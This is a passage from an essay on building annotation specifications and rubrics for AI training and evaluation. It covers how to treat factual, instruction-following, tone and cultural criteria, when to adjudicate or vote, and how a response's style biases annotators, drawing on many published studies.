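Disagreement among experts raises a related objection. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety testing of AI for mental health, attributes experts' disagreements to different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't reconcile. This suggests that questions for qualified clinicians aren't always convergent, so developers have a reason to classify the question itself instead of relying on the credentials of the people who answer it. For example, clinicians may differ on how directly a reply should ask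 about suicidal thoughts, but whether it gives the right number for a crisis line is a matter of fact.

### One target for everything

The second premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose that half of a set of messages give the wrong date, and that two annotators make independent mistakes, equally often in both directions. If each is right with probability a, their kappa is

kappa = (2a − 1)²

A target of 0.8 then allows each annotator an error rate of about 5%. A target of 0.3, chosen so that tone can pass, allows about 23%. A compromise of 0.5 still allows each annotator to get 15% of the dates wrong, and the descriptive group in the hate-speech experiment, with a kappa of 0.20, would miss even that target.

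If a project sets no agreement target and lets the majority decide, it discards a minority's tastes along with its mistakes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to respect diversity can do the same if they end by selecting one of several acceptable answers.

Another option is to keep the whole label distribution for every criterion. This preserves minority views on tone, but it also preserves wrong answers about dates, and the training algorithm then has to distinguish the two. The developer usually knows that a date has a right answer, so there is no benefit in leaving that information out of training.

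Coyne concedes that splitting the criteria into separate pipelines takes more computing power, and that his proposal leaves open how much each should count when they conflict. He replies that a single combined score already weights the criteria, without anyone having chosen the weights.

### Switching between the two questions

The third premise has the least evidence. Röttger and colleagues gave each group one kind of instruction, so their experiment shows that different people can follow different instructions, but not that one person can judge a date strictly and then, a few seconds later, give her honest reaction to the tone without letting one judgment affect the other.

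Annotators' answers depend on the question they are asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and rules for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals. For each code, the team took 2,000 images or texts and collected judgments from 20 people per item in each of two conditions. One group saw no rule and only said which of the features were present, and the team counted any of them as a violation. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

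People were less likely to find a violation when they judged the rule directly, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Telling the people who labelled features what the judgement was about, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference. Models trained on the feature labels found more violations than people did.

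This complicates the advice to divide a mixed criterion into checkable parts. A developer who asks annotators "Does the message contain casual phrases?" and fails every message that does will probably fail more messages than if the annotators read the house style and judged compliance themselves. Either method can be appropriate, but the developer should ask the question whose answer they intend to use.

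Switching can also fail in the other direction, when an annotator who has just checked a date and counted words treats the tone question as another test with a right answer. Or she may have no opinion and make one up because the form requires one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to responses with no underlying preference, and warns that researchers can't yet tell where a given annotation falls. An "I don't mind either way" option would catch some of these cases, and asking the same question again to see whether the answer changes would catch others.

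A developer can test the premise in a small pilot by randomly assigning some annotators to answer both kinds of question about each message and others to answer only one kind, then comparing the groups' accuracy on known dates and their label distributions for tone. If the mixed group does worse, the developer can assign the two kinds of criteria to different people, or to the same people on different days. The argument for splitting holds either way, because it requires only that the developer can get each kind of answer from somebody. Another reason for caution is that a response's style can influence judgements of its accuracy.

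### Prescribing a house tone

A developer may want its chatbot to have the same tone for everyone, rather than a tone that reflects a range of opinions. Coyne thinks it is entitled to this because its reputation is at stake in how its model talks, and because the designers' property rights mean that outsiders have no moral claim to be consulted on whether the default voice is excited or neutral. For style, he recommends that annotators extend the designers' preferences, perhaps adding what they know about customers. If the developer writes those preferences down in enough detail, tone becomes a convergent criterion by rule.

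The entitlement seems weaker for text that users send under their own names. The landlord in Osaka will judge the tenant, not the company whose model drafted the message. Coyne distinguishes a chatbot's own style from the cultural appropriateness of a tone. In his view, a community's beliefs determine whether a tone is appropriate, and annotators can provide evidence about this.

Published documents on model behavior prescribe tone only in part. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave. In February 2025, the company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" but adaptable. The October version, *Model Spec* (2025), allowed personalization and localization to change only "guideline"-level principles, apart from legal compliance. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style are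 at this level, so a model may adjust them to cues in the conversation. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction can change them.

These levels determine who may change a behavior, not whether annotators should agree about it. Still, the result looks similar to the split between objective and subjective criteria, since accuracy stays fixed and tone can vary.

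OpenAI moved further away from prescribing style in October 2026, when it reorganized the Model Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired much of the detailed style guidance and added defaults on following relevant social norms. Annotators can check a formatting rule against the text, but they may know different social norms if they come from different places.

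Anthropic also leaves much of tone to context. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that guides its models' training, generally favors good judgement over strict rules. Businesses that build on Claude can change its default behavior within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the limits the business sets. In one example, a business has told Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The instruction may have been about formality or about language. If nothing else settles which, Claude might answer formally in both English and French.

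The same document does rule out some ways of speaking. Claude shouldn't lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, or be condescending about their ability to make their own decisions. A developer could fairly easily turn the rule against lecturing into a prescriptive question by giving examples of what counts as a lecture. Condescension is harder, because a warning that one reader finds patronizing may be welcome to another. A consistent policy on it would need guidelines closer to the long ones in the hate-speech experiment than to the one-sentence definition.

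### Who draws the line

Making a criterion convergent by rule means deciding that some people's views won't affect its labels. That is a value judgement, and under the fourth premise, someone must have the standing to make it. Röttger and colleagues warn that the process can disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people have no part in it.

What looks like one question can also have a factual part and a part that depends on opinion. Coyne considers whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, so a response that names the wrong candidate contains an error. But Coyne would have a representative group of the public, rather than the company, decide whether the chatbot should engage with a politically controversial question at all.

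At present, companies mostly decide. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company also says public feedback has led to many changes. Annotators usually have less influence. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 papers on subjective annotation and found that researchers typically fix the labels in advance and rarely change them. When no label fits, an annotator may only be able to choose "unsure" or "neutral".

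A developer that decides which criteria are objective has an interest in the result, so it could present its own taste as fact or call an embarrassing error a matter of opinion. Refusing to classify the criteria doesn't remove this danger, because the developer's majority votes, filters and overall scores still determine whose answers count, and outsiders have no stated decision to contest. Publishing the classification lets outsiders criticize it but gives them no power to change it. When the stakes are high enough, that is a reason to use Coyne's representative panel and have the developer commit to accepting its decisions.

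Coyne also describes a dishonest version, in which a company claims to follow experts or the public while keeping control, so that responsibility for harm appears to shift to those groups. Accurate label names help prevent this. A label that records compliance with a company's style guide should be called "follows house style", because "suitable tone" would suggest that the annotators had approved of the tone.

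For each criterion, the specification should record who classified it, why, and how someone can object. Wan and colleagues suggest letting annotators add their own labels, explain their choices and help revise the scheme as they work. On a prescriptive criterion, annotators need a separate box for objections, so that they can apply the rule and still dispute it. Suppose several annotators pass a message because it greets the landlord by surname, as the house style requires, but note that many people in Japan would find a bare surname rude. Agreement would be perfect and adjudicators would find nothing to correct, so the developer would learn only from the notes that the rule was bad.

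## Factual and instruction-following criteria

Annotators can disagree on a criterion even when the specification calls it convergent. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built from peer reviews of scientific papers, used two language models to label 800 of the reviewers' claims and a person to resolve disagreements. The models disagreed on 41.4% of the claims that the reviewed paper could settle and 38.2% of the claims that were matters of opinion. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians also agreed less about whether a medical answer was accurate or followed instructions than about whether it was fair. Agreement on such criteria depends heavily on how the developer collects the labels.

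### Checking one claim at a time

Suppose a response says that the Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, limited the German army to 200,000 men and banned German submarines. The date and the ban are right, but the limit was 100,000. An annotator judging whether the response is accurate must check all three claims and answer no if any is false.

Many annotators seem to go by their general impression instead. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of summaries in which each summary had a single human label, either faithful to the source document or not. They had five language models score every sentence separately. If people had applied the strict rule, their labels should have tracked the lowest sentence score in each summary more closely than the average. The labels tracked the average more closely with all five models in two collections, and with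 three of the five in the other two. A reviewer then checked 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had passed, and confirmed 61 as real errors.

It is safer to have annotators label each claim and let a program apply the rule that one false claim fails the response. However, automatically splitting text into claims introduces errors, so *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) checks AI-written research reports one sentence at a time. Somebody can check the split by hand if the response is short, while for a long response annotators can judge whole sentences and highlight the wrong words, which makes it harder to pass a sentence for being mostly right.

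### What counts as evidence

Annotators will still disagree about a single claim if they consult different sources. As Huang and colleagues point out, a claim can match the source a response cites and still be wrong because the source is out of date. The specification therefore has to specify which evidence counts. Under the guidelines for *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), annotators use only a given source text, not outside knowledge, and ignore style.

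For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators judged each claim once against web evidence and once against Wikipedia. They could answer "Supported", "Not supported" or "Cannot tell from evidence", but could use the last answer only when the evidence was off-topic, vague, incomplete or conflicting. Without that option, annotators have to guess, and their guesses will look like disagreement about the facts.

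Some claims also need a date. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed about 6% of their collected criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Their example is a criterion that requires the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date or source.

People with the same evidence can disagree about whether it is enough to support a claim. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts disagreed about factual claims mostly because some applied the standard more strictly than others. One claim was that "most states" openly see a serious lack of legitimacy in the UN Security Council's structure. One expert might accept a general pattern in governments' speeches, while another might want a count. A specification could settle this by accepting "most" only if a source gives a count of more than half of the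 states, or if an approved source uses the word.

### From separate labels to one answer

A program should do mechanical checks, such as whether a message contains the right date, and a person should take over when the program can't parse a response. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compares a strict text-matching program with two LLM judges on 1,770 answers from AI search systems. Each judge agreed with the program about 96% of the time. Most disagreements came from answers the program couldn't parse, for example because the answer line was in bold. When it could parse the answer, agreement was 98.2%.

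At least two annotators then judge each remaining claim without seeing each other's labels or any automatic label. Peng and colleagues did this for 2,458 items, each pairing a research or coding agent's work with one criterion. They first ran a pilot, chose the most accurate annotation team for each field, trained it and updated the guidelines. Two groups then labeled all the items independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The whole job took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item.

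An adjudicator settles the remaining conflicts by going back to the evidence. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), which tests AI-written reports on the contents of phones, two assessments agreed on 494 of 612 claims. For the other 118, the adjudicator recorded a decision before seeing the competing labels or the reasons for them. This stops an adjudicator from backing the more senior or more persuasive colleague. But hiding the reasons can hide a source that only one annotator found, so a reasonable compromise is to pass on the sources without the labels or names. The adjudicator should be free to answer "cannot tell".

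Experts seem to be much better at weighing evidence than at finding all of it alone. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written reports in their own fields. A quarter of the items were hidden test claims with known answers, and four out of five of these contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right, so they caught at most about three-quarters of the errors. They then reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI systems, and changed a label when the new evidence was stronger. After four rounds their accuracy was 90.9%. Some of that gain comes from the better systems, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adjudication.

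Adjudicated labels can still be wrong. For *NewsBench*, senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had accepted and an AI judge had rejected. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, although some remained. Huang and colleagues keep numbered versions of their labels and a log of changes, so that anyone with better evidence can challenge a label later.

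### Why a majority vote doesn't settle a fact

A vote is cheaper than adjudication, and it works well against random slips. If three annotators make independent mistakes and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

| Chance that each annotator is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
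| 40% | 35% | 32% |

Voting helps only when most people would judge the claim correctly. If most annotators would miss a convincing error, as in the bottom row of the table, adding annotators makes the result worse. Even the specialists in the DeepFact study, who were 60.8% accurate, would reach only about 66% by voting in threes. Real annotators also share mistakes, because they find the same misleading page or trust the same confident sentence, so voting usually helps less than the table suggests.

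A vote also gives a guess the same weight as a researched answer. If two annotators accept "200,000 men" from memory and a third has read the treaty, the third annotator's answer should stand.

LLM judges have the same problem. When Peng and colleagues asked one model the same question repeatedly and took the majority answer, most of the improvement came within three to five votes, since further votes can't correct an error the model makes every time. But different models make different errors. For three of the strongest judges, the errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding tasks. Disagreement between models is therefore an easy way to find claims that a person should check.

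### When the same conflict keeps coming back

If adjudicators keep settling the same dispute, the specification needs a new rule. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes how the data company Surge AI tests the wording of its criteria. A criterion's writer grades a response by hand and checks whether an LLM judge agrees. If it doesn't, and the wording turns out to be ambiguous, the writer revises it. The writer then edits the response so that the correct grade changes, and checks that the judge's grade changes too.

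One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge objected to the words "his heart". Changing the criterion to "poetic alliteration" and defining the term fixed the problem. Developers can run the same test on human annotators. After changing a rule, they also have to relabel the earlier items it affects, or the dataset's labels for that rule will follow two different standards.

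### Three kinds of instruction

Instruction following needs its own criteria, because a response can obey every instruction and be false, or be true and ignore the request. The tenant writing to the landlord in Osaka might give any of these instructions:

| Instruction | What settles whether the response followed it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "At most 80 words" | A count | A program checks it |
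| "Explain why I'm leaving early" | A careful reading of the message | Two annotators judge it, and an adjudicator settles conflicts |
| "In English and Japanese, in at most 80 words" | What the user meant by the limit, which the request leaves open | The specification lists acceptable readings, and annotators check the response against them |

Programs are good at checking constraints on the text itself. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for two sentences without the letter "e". The response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree", which has four. A program will catch these even when a tired annotator might miss them, but it checks only what its rule covers. Mehta and colleagues point out that on IFEval, a well-known test of mechanical constraints, a model can pass by writing nonsense as long as it avoids commas and the letter "c". A mechanical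 check therefore needs to be paired with a question about whether the response accomplishes the task.

Other constraints can only be checked by reading the response. Lee and colleagues broke 141 instructions into 653 constraints, and annotators marked whether a response met each one fully, partly or not at all. Three annotators independently labeled a tenth of the instructions and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, so people can agree closely when they judge each constraint separately.

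LLM judges did less well than their accuracy suggests. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled 85.8% of the constraints correctly. But responses fully met 555 of the 653 constraints, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score 85.0%. On macro-F1, which penalizes misses and false alarms and weights the three labels equally, the best judge scored 0.64, while a constant "yes" would score about 0.31. The judges did worst on partly met constraints, which they tended to pass. Newer models may do better, but an LLM judge, like a human annotator, needs a separate minimum score for catching violations.

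Some instructions have several reasonable readings. The tenant's 80-word limit could apply to the whole message or to each language separately. A program can count either way once someone has decided how to count words in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between them. If the specification accepts both readings, a response passes when it satisfies either one, and annotators record which reading they applied. They can then agree on whether the response satisfies a particular reading, even if they disagree about which reading is more natural. If the specification doesn't mention the readings, that disagreement will look like careless counting.

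### How finely to divide a criterion

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has two to ten yes-or-no questions for each prompt, each with exactly one constraint. Mehta and colleagues use 10 to 40 criteria per prompt but warn against splitting criteria as far as possible. They aim for "maximum viable atomicity", the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

For example, the moving date should be one criterion. Suppose a writer split it into three: the message gives a date, the date is in March, and the day is the 31st. A message that says "13 March" would then get two-thirds of the credit, although the landlord would expect the tenant to leave on the wrong day. "Gives the moving date and asks about the deposit" should be two criteria, because a message can usefully do one without the other.

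Splitting criteria means more judgements, so developers are tempted to ask an LLM judge to assess several at once. Peng and colleagues found that this made little difference for research reports. For coding tasks, where the record of an agent's work was about seven times as long, every model they tested was less accurate when judging four or five criteria together, often by more than ten points.

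### When literal wording misleads

A criterion can copy the user's words and still test the wrong thing. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a user wants help with their Spanish but is clearly advanced, since they are reading an economics article in Spanish and can summarize it easily. A criterion based on the request alone would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. Surge AI's writers therefore restate what the user wants, and why, before they write any criteria.

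In one *RubricBench* case, a user asked for a program that converts database queries from one language to another and handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required the response to admit this and state which cases it covered. A model-written rubric treated "all the cases" as a requirement and also required a particular software library the user had never mentioned. A judge using the model-written rubric preferred a partial converter presented as complete over an honest answer.

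On the benchmark's 1,147 response pairs, a judge based on DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the response people preferred 57.8% of the time with its own rubrics and 84.9% with human-written ones. The pairs were selected for difficulty, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary prompts. People supplied both the preferences and the human-written rubrics, so shared standards may explain part of the gap.

Inferring what a user wants leaves more room for disagreement than reading the words literally. It is better for one writer and a reviewer to make that inference once and put it in the criterion than for every annotator to make it separately. Surge AI's writers read several responses before writing criteria, while the RubricBench writers saw only the instruction, so that they wouldn't tailor the criteria to a response. But responses can reveal misreadings that nobody would have predicted, so a writer could draft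 from the instruction and then test the draft on responses that won't enter the dataset.

### Confident wording and factual errors

Even with good criteria, a response's style can affect what annotators say about its facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, published in 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. A hidden instruction told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language or to use complex language. Online annotators marked errors in 1,500 responses. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out responses that refused the request, these shares contained a factual error:

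| Style | According to annotators | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When responses were more assertive, annotators reported fewer errors, while the researchers found more. In cautious responses, annotators reported errors more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive ones, only about one-eleventh as often. Complex language had little effect on what annotators reported.

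The researchers' estimates are based on at most about 60 responses per style, so each has a standard error of around five percentage points. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may explain why they contained fewer errors. None of this explains why annotators found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, when the researchers found nearly twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones.

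In the same study, judgments on one criterion affected judgments on others. In some pairs, one response was an answer to a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these responses irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither kind of error depends on the prompt. The form had a separate field for each kind of error, and the instructions said that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on factuality.

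*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports a related effect, in which cues about a text's source bias people's judgements of logical fallacies more than they bias language models' judgements. A text's source, like how it sounds, has no bearing on whether its reasoning is valid.

### Clinicians' choices and their own safety ratings

Asking experts for an overall preference doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians compared pairs of medical answers without knowing which models had written them, and rated each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria. For 5,168 comparisons, the team could set a clinician's choice beside the same clinician's ratings. The published rates imply the following:

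| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated the same | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

Clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered less accurate or more harmful. But for each criterion, they saw no difference in around two out of five comparisons and chose for some other reason. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria, which also included clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty.

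Elhassan and colleagues also argue that surface features influence preferences slightly more than safety does. They predicted the choices from length, clarity and completeness, then separately from accuracy and harmlessness. The first set scored 0.59 and the second 0.55 on a measure of fit where 0 means no better than chance. All the features together scored only 0.73, so the two sets largely overlap, and the small difference between their scores means little.

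Clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, so they may have given an answer they liked higher marks for everything. If so, their preferences also influenced the safety ratings, which partly explains the low rate of contradictions in the table.

### Keeping the judgements apart

Annotators may let a response's tone influence their accuracy ratings even when the two have separate fields. One remedy is to use separate passes, so that annotators finish the factual labels before they see any question about style. In the factual pass, they preferably work from a list of claims in plain wording. A claim such as "The treaty limited the German army to 200,000 men" reads the same whether the original response was confident or hesitant. Whoever prepares the list has to keep any hedge that changes the meaning, since "may have limited" is a different claim.

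Using different annotators for facts and style stops an annotator's judgment of one from influencing their judgment of the other. It also lets the developer choose fact-checkers for their knowledge. But the style of a response can still influence the fact-checkers. In the 2023 experiment, confident wording affected the people looking for errors even though a separate group rated how assertive the responses were.

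Developers can deal with that by rewriting both responses in the same style before anyone checks the facts, but it is hard to do this without changing the content. Lee and colleagues had a language model make light rewrites that should have left every label unchanged, and kept only 201 of 282 after human review. Most of the failures involved responses under tight constraints. Style matching therefore suits factual claims better than word limits or required formats, which annotators should check on the original text.

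It also helps to give annotators the right answer. Mehta and colleagues recommend writing it into the criterion, so that a judge only has to compare the response with it. A confident tone is less likely to sway a judge who is asked "Does the response give the limit as 100,000 men?" than one who is asked "Is the limit correct?" *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how AI systems report statistics, gives an LLM judge the correct interpretation of the data. The judge then records separately whether a response changed the conclusion or only the tone.

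To test whether style still affects the factual labels, a developer can plant the same errors in a confident and a hesitant version of each response and compare how many the annotators catch. With 100 errors in each version, the difference between catch rates of 60% and 80% would be about three standard errors. Each annotator should see only one version of a response, because someone who has already found an error will recognize it in the other version.

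## Tone and cultural criteria

Before deciding what to do with disagreements about tone, a developer has to work out what the annotators are disagreeing about.

### What annotators differ about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated why annotators made different choices between the same two responses. They used about 10,000 pairs of responses from MultiPref and about 12,000 from HelpSteer2, including individual annotations that NVIDIA's filter had removed. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair and either called a tie or said which response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately, so the team inferred their preferences from the difference between the two helpfulness scores.

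A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses.

The team then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
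|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for a beginner |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe the server, or show its command prompt |
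| Errors | 14% | 24% | A wrong method for a problem in number theory |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Solving a garbled sum, or saying that it can't be solved |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a prejudiced question |

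The columns add up to about 160% because many disagreements had more than one cause. The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due to its prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built to test harmlessness, and those prompts give a model more reason to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not mistakes. The table broadly supports this, but errors played a part in about one in seven disagreements in MultiPref and one in four in HelpSteer2. A developer who treated every disagreement as legitimate variation would keep those errors in the data. The team also inferred the causes from the responses rather than asking the annotators for their reasons.

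The causes aren't always obvious. Three of the researchers independently labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappas, which counted any difference between two people's lists of causes as complete disagreement, were 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. By Krippendorff's standards, only the MultiPref alpha is high enough for tentative conclusions. The samples are also small. In a sample of 100 pairs, a share such as 38% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

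Tone can matter in several of the ten categories, such as aesthetic taste and the wording of refusals, though none of them is called "tone". The most common cause of disagreement is verbosity. For example, one answer about the necklace has 356 words and the other 53, which nobody disputes, but annotators disagree about how long the answer should be.

### How formal a message is and how formal it should be

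The criterion "The tone is suitably formal" requires annotators to judge both how formal a message is and how formal it should be. Annotators can agree on the first but may have good reasons to differ on the second.

Suppose five annotators read the very formal message B to the landlord in Osaka. The developer asks them how formal it is and how formal it should be, both on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Annotator | How formal is it? | How formal should it be? | Resulting verdict |
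|---|---|---|---|
| Aiko | 5 | 5 | Suitable |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | Suitable |
| Chloe | 5 | 4 | Too formal |
| Daniel | 5 | 3 | Too formal |
| Emma | 3 | 5 | Too casual |

If the developer had asked only "Is the tone suitable?", the annotators would have given two yeses and three noes. The separate answers explain the split. Chloe and Daniel read the message the same way as Aiko and Ben but want it to be less formal. Emma wants the same formality as Aiko and Ben but thinks the message is less formal than that. If the message is in Japanese, she may have missed that its verbs are in a humble form. A reviewer should raise that with Emma but has no reason to correct Chloe or Daniel.

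Annotators can agree on a message's level of formality because they can identify it from features of the text. French messages address the reader as *tu* or *vous*, and Japanese ones use plain or polite verb endings. English has fewer fixed markers, but annotators can still look at the greeting, contractions and slang. The specification should give a sample message for each point on the scale, in each language, so that a 4 means roughly the same thing to everyone.

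Annotators may not agree on the level of formality. HelpSteer2's verbosity and complexity scales are also descriptive, and annotators agreed poorly on them. Neither HelpSteer2 nor the newer cultural benchmarks have separate questions for the actual and ideal levels of formality, so a developer should run a pilot to test whether annotators agree on the actual level, and add clearer examples if they don't.

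Formality and warmth also need separate scales, because a message can be both formal and friendly. Message A is friendly and message B is very formal, but an annotator who dislikes B may find it cold without minding its formality.

Sometimes a rule fixes the ideal level, as when the user asks for a formal message or the developer prescribes a house style. Annotators then only need to report the response's level, and a program can compare it with the requirement. Otherwise, the ideal level is a variable criterion, and the dataset should keep the full range of annotators' answers.

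Refusals raise the same two questions. An annotator can identify whether a refusal criticizes the user for asking, but whether it should is a separate question. An LLM judge that only picks the better refusal will hide people's disagreement about the second question. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on MultiPref pairs in which people disagreed about two refusals. When only one refusal contained judgmental language, the judge preferred it 65% of the time and the other 25%. It chose a refusal that plainly stated an inability to help 22% of the time and the alternative 71%. A developer who used this judge to score "suitable tone" would unintentionally take a side in this disagreement.

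### Facts, propriety and preference

"Culturally appropriate" can refer to facts about a culture, to its norms of propriety, or to what an individual prefers. The message to the landlord raises all of these:

| What the criterion concerns | Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the culture | Does the message use the right Japanese word for a refundable deposit? | Check a reliable source |
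| A norm of propriety | Would most people in Osaka find this greeting rude from a tenant? | Consult a documented norm, or ask a sample of people there |
| An individual preference | Would you be comfortable sending this message? | Record each person's answer |

Factual claims about a culture are right or wrong regardless of which country the annotator comes from. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in AI responses, includes a response about an environmental science degree at an Indonesian university that doesn't offer one at bachelor's level, so any annotator who accepts the response is wrong.

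Norms of propriety concern what people in a community expect of each other. In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) used data from nine existing benchmarks to build a model that detects cultural errors. In one item, a man arrives at a dinner in Peru and walks past the other guests to find his friend. The reference answer is that this isn't acceptable, because guests should greet everyone present. One Peruvian who doesn't mind being ignored wouldn't disprove the norm.

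A specification that asks about a norm, rather than the annotator's own reaction, should state whose norm it means, in what situation, and as of what date. According to the notes on Peru, guests may decline a drink but could cause offense by refusing a substantial meal, and the custom of inviting late-afternoon visitors to stay for a light meal is dying out.

Giving a grader the norm in writing makes these judgments more like rule-following. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 1,636 norms and used language models to turn them into social scenarios from 19 cultures. The scenarios don't state the norm, so a system has to recognize it and suggest suitable behavior. An automatic grader receives the norm and scores the suggestion from 1 to 5. On a sample of answers, human annotators reached an alpha of 0.70 with each other, and the grader reached 0.73 with them. That is decent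 agreement for a cultural judgment, but each scenario was designed around one known norm. Real requests may involve several conflicting norms, or one that nobody has written down.

Preferences cause trouble when a dataset treats them as facts. Some *ExCAM* items ask a model to answer a survey question as a typical person from a particular country. In one example, the model's answer for Malaysia, "Not well at all", counts as an error because the most common answer there was "Not too well". A survey can show which answer is most common, so "Which answer do most Malaysians give?" would be a sound convergent criterion. But a Malaysian who answers "Not well at all" hasn't made a mistake about their own culture. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may give too much weight to the most common opinion in a country.

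A response can also get the facts right and still misuse them. *JuICE* used a language model to extract cultural claims from responses and check them against web searches. In 2,122 sentences, the search supported a claim in a passage that annotators had marked as wrong. One response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, then tied it specifically to mourning the dead at funerals. To the Korean annotators, the word has a much broader, historical meaning.

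### Noticing an error and judging its seriousness

*JuICE* also provides some evidence on how often native speakers accept each other's cultural objections. Its 44 annotators, from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, read 1,050 responses to everyday requests, such as writing a story or giving advice, in English and in their country's main language. Two annotators independently highlighted anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong and explained why. Each then reviewed the other's objections.

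The second person confirmed between 64% and 87% of the first person's objections, depending on the country and language. These rates probably overstate how often two people would notice the same problem independently, because the second person had already seen the first person's objection.

*JuICE* calls errors "thin" if people can readily verify them, like a misspelling or a false fact, and "thick" if they require interpretation, like an unsuitable tone or an odd connotation. Annotators confirmed the smallest share of objections for American responses in English, where 70% of the errors people found were thick, and the largest share for Bangladeshi responses in Bengali, where 36% were. This suggests that people confirm verifiable errors more readily, but the other settings fit the pattern less neatly. Korean responses in Korean had a slightly higher share of thick errors than Indonesian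 responses in Indonesian (48% against 45%), yet annotators confirmed a larger share of the objections to them (79% against 72%).

The dataset keeps an error only if every human reviewer accepts it. This produces a cautious list but discards objections that divided the reviewers. An adjudicator should re-examine those objections when the criterion is convergent, such as whether a university offers a degree, but disagreement about tone is itself useful data.

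LLM judges are especially poor at detecting thick errors, such as missing cultural context. The six best judges in the study found 38% to 69% of factual errors about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of the cases of missing cultural context. Newer models may do better, but a developer should still measure a judge's performance on each kind of error separately.

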